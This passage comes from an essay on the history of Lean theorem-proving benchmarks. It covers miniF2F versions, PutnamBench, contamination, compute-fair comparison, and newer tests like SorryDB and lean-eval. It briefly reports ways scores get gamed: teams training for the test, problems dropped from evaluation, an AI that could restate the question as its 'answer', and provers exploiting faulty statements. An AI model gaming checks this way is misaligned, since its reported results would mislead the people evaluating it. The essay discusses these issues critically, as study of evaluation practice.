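Xin agreed that comparison was difficult and thought every simple rule would be unfair to some provers. Comparing provers at the same k penalizes those that write a whole proof at once, since they run Lean only k times. Comparing them at the same number of model calls penalizes tree searches, which need many calls to build one proof.

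Rute's preferred solution was to plot the score against computing effort. His experiments for *Graph2Tac* had suggested that each doubling of the time adds roughly the same number of percentage points. In July 2024, in George Tsoukalas's thread *PutnamBench* (2024), he argued that such a plot would show whether a high score came from a good method or from a lot of computing. Authors could make the plot from data they already had.

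The discussion concerned AlphaProof, which had spent up to three days on a single IMO problem. Andy Jiang replied that it was good for a method to be able to use three days and huge amounts of computing, because it would probably keep improving as computing became cheaper. This is a fair argument for valuing AlphaProof, but its scores still aren't comparable with those of a prover that had a few minutes. A plot would also serve Jiang's purpose, because it would show whether a method keeps improving.

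Rute also suggested ranking provers by how fast their scores rise. The mathematician Will Sawin objected that the rise must slow down, because no score can pass 100%, and that two provers' curves can cross, as in the table above, where A is ahead at 32 attempts and B is ahead at 100. He thought provers could be safely compared only at the same budget. Rute mostly agreed but still wanted the plots, because a single score doesn't show whether the curves cross.

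Buzzard wrote in April 2025 that he did not mind how many attempts a system needed, and wanted to know how long a proof it could find. Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, objected that by this standard he could prove theorems with a random number generator. He wanted developers to report the number of arithmetic operations, which is harder to manipulate than the number of attempts.

### Should a benchmark stay frozen?

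Versions of miniF2F began to multiply because people reasonably wanted to fix its errors. But every fix changes the test, as Buzzard pointed out in May 2024, which undermines comparisons with published scores. Myers thought the right choice depended on the purpose. A set that never changes may be best for comparing AIs, but a claim to have solved IMO problems needs statements that match the real ones.

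In June 2024 Rute leaned towards a stable benchmark, "warts and all", and suspected that he was in the minority. His reason was that the developers of some older provers had abandoned them, so nobody could rerun them on a new set and only their published scores remained.

Eric Wieser, another Lean developer, made the case for corrections in March 2025. He accepted that they can invalidate old results, but said that updates to Lean or Mathlib can too, since they may make a problem easier or harder. He argued that freezing a benchmark together with its software would favor provers that do well on an old version of Lean and are less useful to people who work with the current one. A post in Andy Jiang's thread noted that DeepSeek had left out benchmark problems that didn't work with the old version of Lean it used to test DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In May 2025 Wieser added that a dataset should either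 stay unchanged, with no promise that it contains the real competition questions, or be corrected continually. Auguste Poiroux, who maintains a corrected version of another benchmark, preferred continual correction, with a version number beside every score.

Lean users tried to agree on an official miniF2F in September 2024. Fabian Glöckle suggested adding Harmonic's fixes to Yang's copy and offered to maintain a new repository for at least 18 months. Rute thought that was too short and wanted a non-profit to take over. He also asked what would happen to the papers that had used Yang's copy. Several people offered help, but there was still no common version by the following spring.

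By May 2025 Rute had moved closer to Wieser's position. He told DeepSeek that there was "no right solution". The company could keep Numina's version, which had the best published scores but many faulty statements, or adopt Harmonic's, which he considered the cleanest, and restore the original split. Above all, he asked DeepSeek not to create another version without first building consensus. Less than five hours later, Justin Asher posted another version, which combined Harmonic's statements with the original split, as Rute had recommended.

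Ospanov and colleagues released their two versions in November 2025. *Discover and Prove* (2026) made another, which corrects about 15 statements and no longer gives the prover answers that contestants had to find. Developers could satisfy both Rute's wish for continuity and Wieser's for accuracy, at least for provers that still run, by naming the exact version they used and testing older provers on it as well. *MiniF2F* had already asked developers to name the version in 2021, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in 2026 that papers rarely do.

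## Do high scores carry over to new problems, and what tests did Rute want instead?

Leading provers can now solve new competition problems. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems in that year's Putnam Competition, an exam for North American undergraduates, before the competition ended. Leanstral's score of 28.9% on contributions to the Fermat project suggests that work on live Lean projects is still much harder. For earlier provers, such as GPT-f and the first Aristotle, the only evidence of performance on new problems is their developers' impressions.

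### Training for the test

In June 2024, in Sid's thread on Aristotle, Rute wrote that he was "really worried that MiniF2F is outliving its usefulness". One reason was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimize for it. Many teams were choosing their training data to suit miniF2F. He thought it was unclear whether their methods would help with unfinished proofs in real Lean projects, or even with that year's competitions.

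Another reason was contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. miniF2F had been online for three years, and Rute thought it had "somewhat leaked". Even if it hadn't, the original competition problems probably had, along with similar collections such as Compfiles, a public library of competition problems formalized in Lean. He joked that he should train a model on Compfiles and test it on miniF2F. In April 2025, he wrote in Liu's CombiBench thread that InternLM-Math's developers had trained on test problems that were already in a public formal collection.

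In November 2024, in *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs* (Rute, 2024), Rute called Harmonic's 90% score a "great example" of training for the test, but conceded that this "isn't necessarily wrong". He also suspected that DeepSeek was accidentally training on test problems, but gave no evidence. Thomas Zhu, who had worked on miniCTX, offered some support for the general worry that miniF2F scores may not carry over to new problems. MiniCTX tests provers on theorems from recent Lean projects, and his team had found techniques that greatly improved results there but had no effect on miniF2F, so a developer who looked only at miniF2F would have discarded them.

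### Leaked proofs and leaked solutions

A model may have seen a problem's formal proof, which Tsoukalas called direct contamination, or only a solution in ordinary language, which he called indirect. For example, Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam asks for a proof that every product ab of two integers greater than 1 equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. The trick is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and the rest is routine algebra. A model that has read a Lean proof can copy it, while one that has read only an ordinary solution knows the trick but still has to write the proof in Lean. Rute argued that in the second case the test measures autoformalization, the translation of known mathematics into a formal language.

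That translation used to be hard. When Tsoukalas gave this problem to four general-purpose models in March 2025, all four found the right substitution, but their proofs failed on details of Lean. Ralph Furman suspected that models had memorized the trick, so he removed the problem's name and reworded the statement. Most of the models he tried still worked out a solution. Memorization was probably not essential, at least for this easy problem.

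Developers can't easily rule out leaks. The makers of Llemma, an open mathematical language model, removed the benchmark ProofNet from their own training data. But they had built Llemma on a model from Meta, and Rute pointed out that outsiders didn't know what data Meta had used. Auguste Poiroux answered that Meta's data ended in September 2022, before ProofNet came out, though he granted that Meta might have added ProofNet during later fine-tuning.

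Polu had raised the issue himself in September 2021, when Buzzard asked in the *MiniF2F* thread whether the results involved anything a mathematician would call cheating. GPT-f had first trained on web text, which contained no Lean but might have included ordinary solutions to the problems. Polu strongly believed that removing these solutions would not change the results, and he planned to check. As evidence, he said that the web text dated from 2020 and that his models did not do surprisingly badly on AMC problems from 2021, which he had just formalized. This was the right kind of test, but he gave no score, and a single AMC paper has only 25 questions.

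Swope answered a similar question about Aristotle in July 2024, saying it was hard to know how much leaked solutions helped. Aristotle had done about as well on new problems that Harmonic had written itself, but the company had not yet measured this. Swope also said he would be surprised if a few ordinary solutions made much difference, because writing a Lean proof is a very different task. That argument was stronger when models struggled with Lean, because a model that writes it fluently can have little left to do once it knows the trick.

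### New problems every year

Rute had already suggested a way around the problem in August 2023, when he proposed a contest for AI provers that work in Lean, Isabelle or Coq in *Automatic Theorem Proving Competitions* (Rute, 2023). He considered benchmarks more useful in general, since people can work on them at any time, but a contest with new problems would remove the worry that a model had already seen them. The problems had to be new because banning models trained on internet text would have excluded the most advanced systems.

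The replies were encouraging, but Adam Kurkiewicz thought that even a talented formalizer would struggle to produce more than a couple of problems a week suitable for a contest. Zhangir Azerbayev offered to help organize one, but expected a few more generations of GPT to solve IMO and Putnam problems. He turned out to be much closer than Kurkiewicz, who wouldn't have been surprised if the IMO Grand Challenge had stood for another 20 years.

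Rute called testing on material newer than the model "the optimal approach", and he admired MathArena, which tests language models on competitions as soon as they end. In June 2024 he suggested a committee that would translate each year's competitions into Lean, Isabelle and Coq and persuade researchers to test their models on them, including older models. He expected "a lot of thankless work" and thought this was why nobody had done it. Somebody also has to write the formal statements quickly. During the 2025 IMO, Rute asked teams attempting it in Lean whether they would use statements written by AI, by hand, or by Myers.

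The attempts at the 2025 Putnam used fresh problems, as Rute wanted, but not the tasks that Lean users care about, which he also wanted. They also had no common organizer or rules. AxiomProver's first eight solutions can't have come from published solutions, and it found the other four over the following days. With only 12 problems, the standard error of a score of 8 is about 14 percentage points.

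Six weeks after the exam, Junqi Liu (2026) announced in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* a perfect score for a system built on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-5.2. Myers asked whether the team had frozen the system before the exam or adjusted it after seeing the problems. He regarded repeated adjustment as closer to a collaboration between people and AI. Liu replied that the agent had decided how to split up the hardest problem, and that the team had calculated the budgets afterwards. Liu didn't say that the team had frozen the system, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than a solution found on exam day.

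### PutnamBench by Rute's standards

Tsoukalas and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin released PutnamBench in July 2024, initially with 640 Putnam problems from 1962 onwards. Rute valued its central leaderboard and maintained repository, though he described it as "not perfect". He complained that with miniF2F, whoever published a paper "controls the narrative".

PutnamBench is only partly protected against leaks. Tsoukalas and colleagues publish no proofs, and they argue on the benchmark's site that direct contamination is impossible because nobody has written formal proofs of the problems. That may have been true at launch, but most of the problems are old, and informal solutions are easy to find. Rute also pointed out that people enjoy formalizing Putnam problems, and companies publish their provers' solutions. Axiom Math, for example, has put its Lean proofs for the 2025 exam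 online, and PutnamBench's maintainers planned from the start to add future exams.

Leaving out proofs also makes errors harder to find. Wieser had warned before the release that people are far more likely to misstate a theorem that nobody has formally proved, and Tsoukalas agreed. On launch day, David Renshaw and Adam Topaz each found a statement in which a condition was only a default value, which Lean lets a prover replace. Wieser found a problem about triangles in three-dimensional space that used their volume, which is always zero, instead of their area. Eight months later, Myers thought the benchmark's formula for that problem still didn't give the area.

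Rute guessed in November 2024 that 10–20% of the statements in benchmarks without proofs, including PutnamBench, had mistakes that made them trivially true or false. Logical Intelligence, the company behind the prover Aleph, later corrected 28 of 672 statements, or about 4% (*Aleph prover*, 2026). This doesn't refute Rute's guess, because volunteers had already been fixing errors for over a year and a prover can easily miss an error that makes its task easier.

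About 60% of Putnam problems also ask for an answer, such as a number or a formula. At launch, Tsoukalas's team inserted the correct answers before testing, so the provers had an easier task than the students. Topaz pointed out that an AI left to fill in the answer itself could repeat the question as its "answer", so evaluators need a rule about which answers count.

PutnamBench was very hard at first. The table below also uses Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a collection of published scores.

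| Date | Prover | Solved in Lean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All methods tested at launch, combined | 1 of 640 | Tsoukalas |
| March 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | Tsoukalas |
| Spring 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49, later 47 | Wizwand, for the later figure |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | Wizwand |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |
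| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | Mistral AI |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |

DeepSeek's lower figure probably leaves out the two proofs of faulty statements. Its prover solved about 7% of PutnamBench, compared with 88.9% of miniF2F's test half. Putnam problems are much harder, so the gap doesn't prove contamination, but it means a high miniF2F score was little evidence of success on harder competition problems.

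In March 2025 Tsoukalas predicted that a general-purpose model would do far better if it could read Lean's error messages and revise its proofs. Aleph works in roughly this way, dividing a problem into smaller ones, trying to prove them, and changing its plan when an attempt fails. In the August 2026 run it averaged 2,538 calls to Lean's checker and $74 in costs per problem. PutnamBench took 25 months to become saturated, meaning that top systems now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

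### Six questions for benchmark makers

In *Lean-based advanced mathematics benchmark* (April 2025), Bowler proposed a test made of new theorems at the level of a PhD student's first problem. Rute replied with six questions for anyone making a formal benchmark. Bowler answered them for his plan, and Poiroux answered them for RLM25, which tests the translation of statements from six Lean projects.

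| Rute's question | Bowler's plan | Poiroux's RLM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it test proving or autoformalization, and does it matter if the AI has seen the proof in English? | Both; the proofs stay unpublished | Autoformalization of statements |
| Are the problems already formalized, or likely to be? | No; mathematicians contribute new results | Yes, but the projects began after the tested models' training |
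| How will you find and correct errors? | Mathematicians and Lean users review each problem | The projects are usually well polished |
| Will you keep up with Lean and Mathlib? | Yearly overhaul, with version numbers | This version stays fixed; new ones probably yearly |
| Is it all right if someone trains specifically for it? | Yes, because a high score should reflect real usefulness | No clear answer yet |
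| Who controls how results are reported? | The organizers run the tests and the leaderboard | The makers collect results in their repository |

Later that month Rute sent the CombiBench team the same list as a "checklist". Bowler's plan satisfies most of it, but because the test would be hidden, Rute, Myers and others couldn't find errors by reading the statements, as they did with CombiBench and ProverBench.

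In November 2024, Alex Meiburg noticed a conflict among Rute's requirements. Rute wanted problems that Lean users care about but were unlikely to formalize, and he wanted a plan for problems whose proofs were already online. Meiburg had "trouble picturing" problems that met all of these requirements. Rute's own list partly addressed this by suggesting that real problems be used as a test only briefly, before their solutions spread.

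### Tests closer to real use

By then Rute doubted that benchmarks were helping the field much. He preferred to see provers do useful work, such as filling gaps in Lean projects or writing verified code. In his January 2025 talk, *The Last Mile*, he proposed a server that would regularly run competing provers, both AI and conventional, on each gap marked `sorry` in these projects and automatically send successful proofs to the project. It would also record each prover's time and cost. Users wouldn't need to run anything on their own laptops, but Rute didn't know who would pay for the server.

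Rute did not claim that the ideas were new, and Junyan Xu had suggested in the 2023 competition thread that a contest could use the gaps in a large Lean project. The day after Rute's talk, Taelman (2025) cited it in *Incentives & sorry-filling leaderboard* and proposed an open competition to fill such gaps. Taelman then built one with Austin Letson, Poiroux and others, who credit the talk as an inspiration. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with gaps from 78 projects and a continuing supply of new ones. This meets Rute's wishes for useful tasks and temporary problems. Statements in unfinished projects can still be wrong, as Poiroux had said in his answers to the six questions.

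Rute's other main proposal, in *Hard proof-based auto-formalization benchmark* (Rute, 2025), was to give an AI a formal statement and a paper that proves it in ordinary language. The AI would write the Lean proof, and only its correctness would count, so nobody would have to judge the quality of a translation. Having seen the ordinary proof in training would matter much less, because the AI would be given it anyway. Rute wanted obscure theorems that nobody was likely to formalize soon, and three checks of every statement. He said he could hardly take part, because the project wasn't compatible with his job.

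One of the first submissions showed how hard the checking would be. Bolton Bailey offered a theorem from his own published paper, under which a certain distance is at least k times some expression, for some constant k. Zhu proved it in one line by choosing k = 0. The paper had also left out the requirement that k be positive, and neither Bailey's adviser nor the reviewers had noticed. Bailey added that a full formal proof wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since he would have used the intended k. So even the surest check Rute had recommended, privately proving every statement, can miss one that is too easy.

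### Similar benchmarks and instant saturation

Meanwhile, other teams kept releasing similar benchmarks. In May 2025, *FormalMATH Benchmarking Formal Mathematical Reasoning of LLM* (Yu, 2025) introduced 5,560 olympiad and undergraduate problems, of which the best model solved 16.46%. Rute worried about "having too many benchmarks which are all the same" and asked what this one added beyond PutnamBench. He found a false statement in about the fourth problem he read.

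Models may soon solve a benchmark even if they score low on it at first. *LeanCat benchmark (category theory in Lean 4)* (Rongge, January 2026) presented 100 problems, of which the best model solved 12% in four attempts. Rute wrote that his "largest worry" was that a leading Lean model would score above 90% immediately. The first problem was already a theorem in Mathlib, and Rute considered the tests "very weak" because they used no specialized Lean provers and allowed so few attempts. Another member of the LeanCat team replied that some of the proofs had required more than 1,000 lines, which Rute accepted as helpful evidence of difficulty. Nobody in the thread reported testing the stronger systems he had named.

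### What exists in 2026

lean-eval is the closest to Rute's autoformalization proposal, although its description doesn't credit him. According to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the problems are hard theorems, preferably with a published ordinary proof. People review each proposed problem, software checks the solutions, and only correctness counts. It therefore meets his requirements for review, objective scoring and a central leaderboard. It does less to prevent leaks, because it includes famous theorems, such as Milnor's discovery of an exotic seven-dimensional sphere, and links to public proofs. The organizer also usually dropped problems that Aristotle could solve in one query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage in the ranking.

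In May 2026, Logical Intelligence reported that the best prover had solved 27 of lean-eval's 55 problems. A later version of lean-eval's leaderboard lists Axiom Prover with 264 solved. The set has grown a great deal, so the higher count alone doesn't mean that lean-eval is close to saturation. MathArena now also has a formal test of 41 theorems from research papers, and the best result in May was 14.

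Vals AI's ProofBench, which is unrelated to Bowler's plan, meets Rute's demand for hidden problems. According to Epoch AI, it uses 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, with statements vetted by Lean experts. Models can search Mathlib and run code over up to 40 turns, which fits Rute's view that benchmarks should test whole systems, not only language models. But outsiders can't check the private statements for errors.

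FLTEval, Mistral AI's test based on the Fermat project, is much closer to everyday work in Lean. It is also far from saturated, with Leanstral scoring 43.2% within eight attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 39.6%. But the contributions it draws on are public and Mistral AI has released the test openly, so later models may train on the solutions. FLTEval also belongs to Mistral AI, where Rute now works, although he argued in 2024 that researchers at companies shouldn't own benchmarks because nobody may maintain them after those researchers leave.
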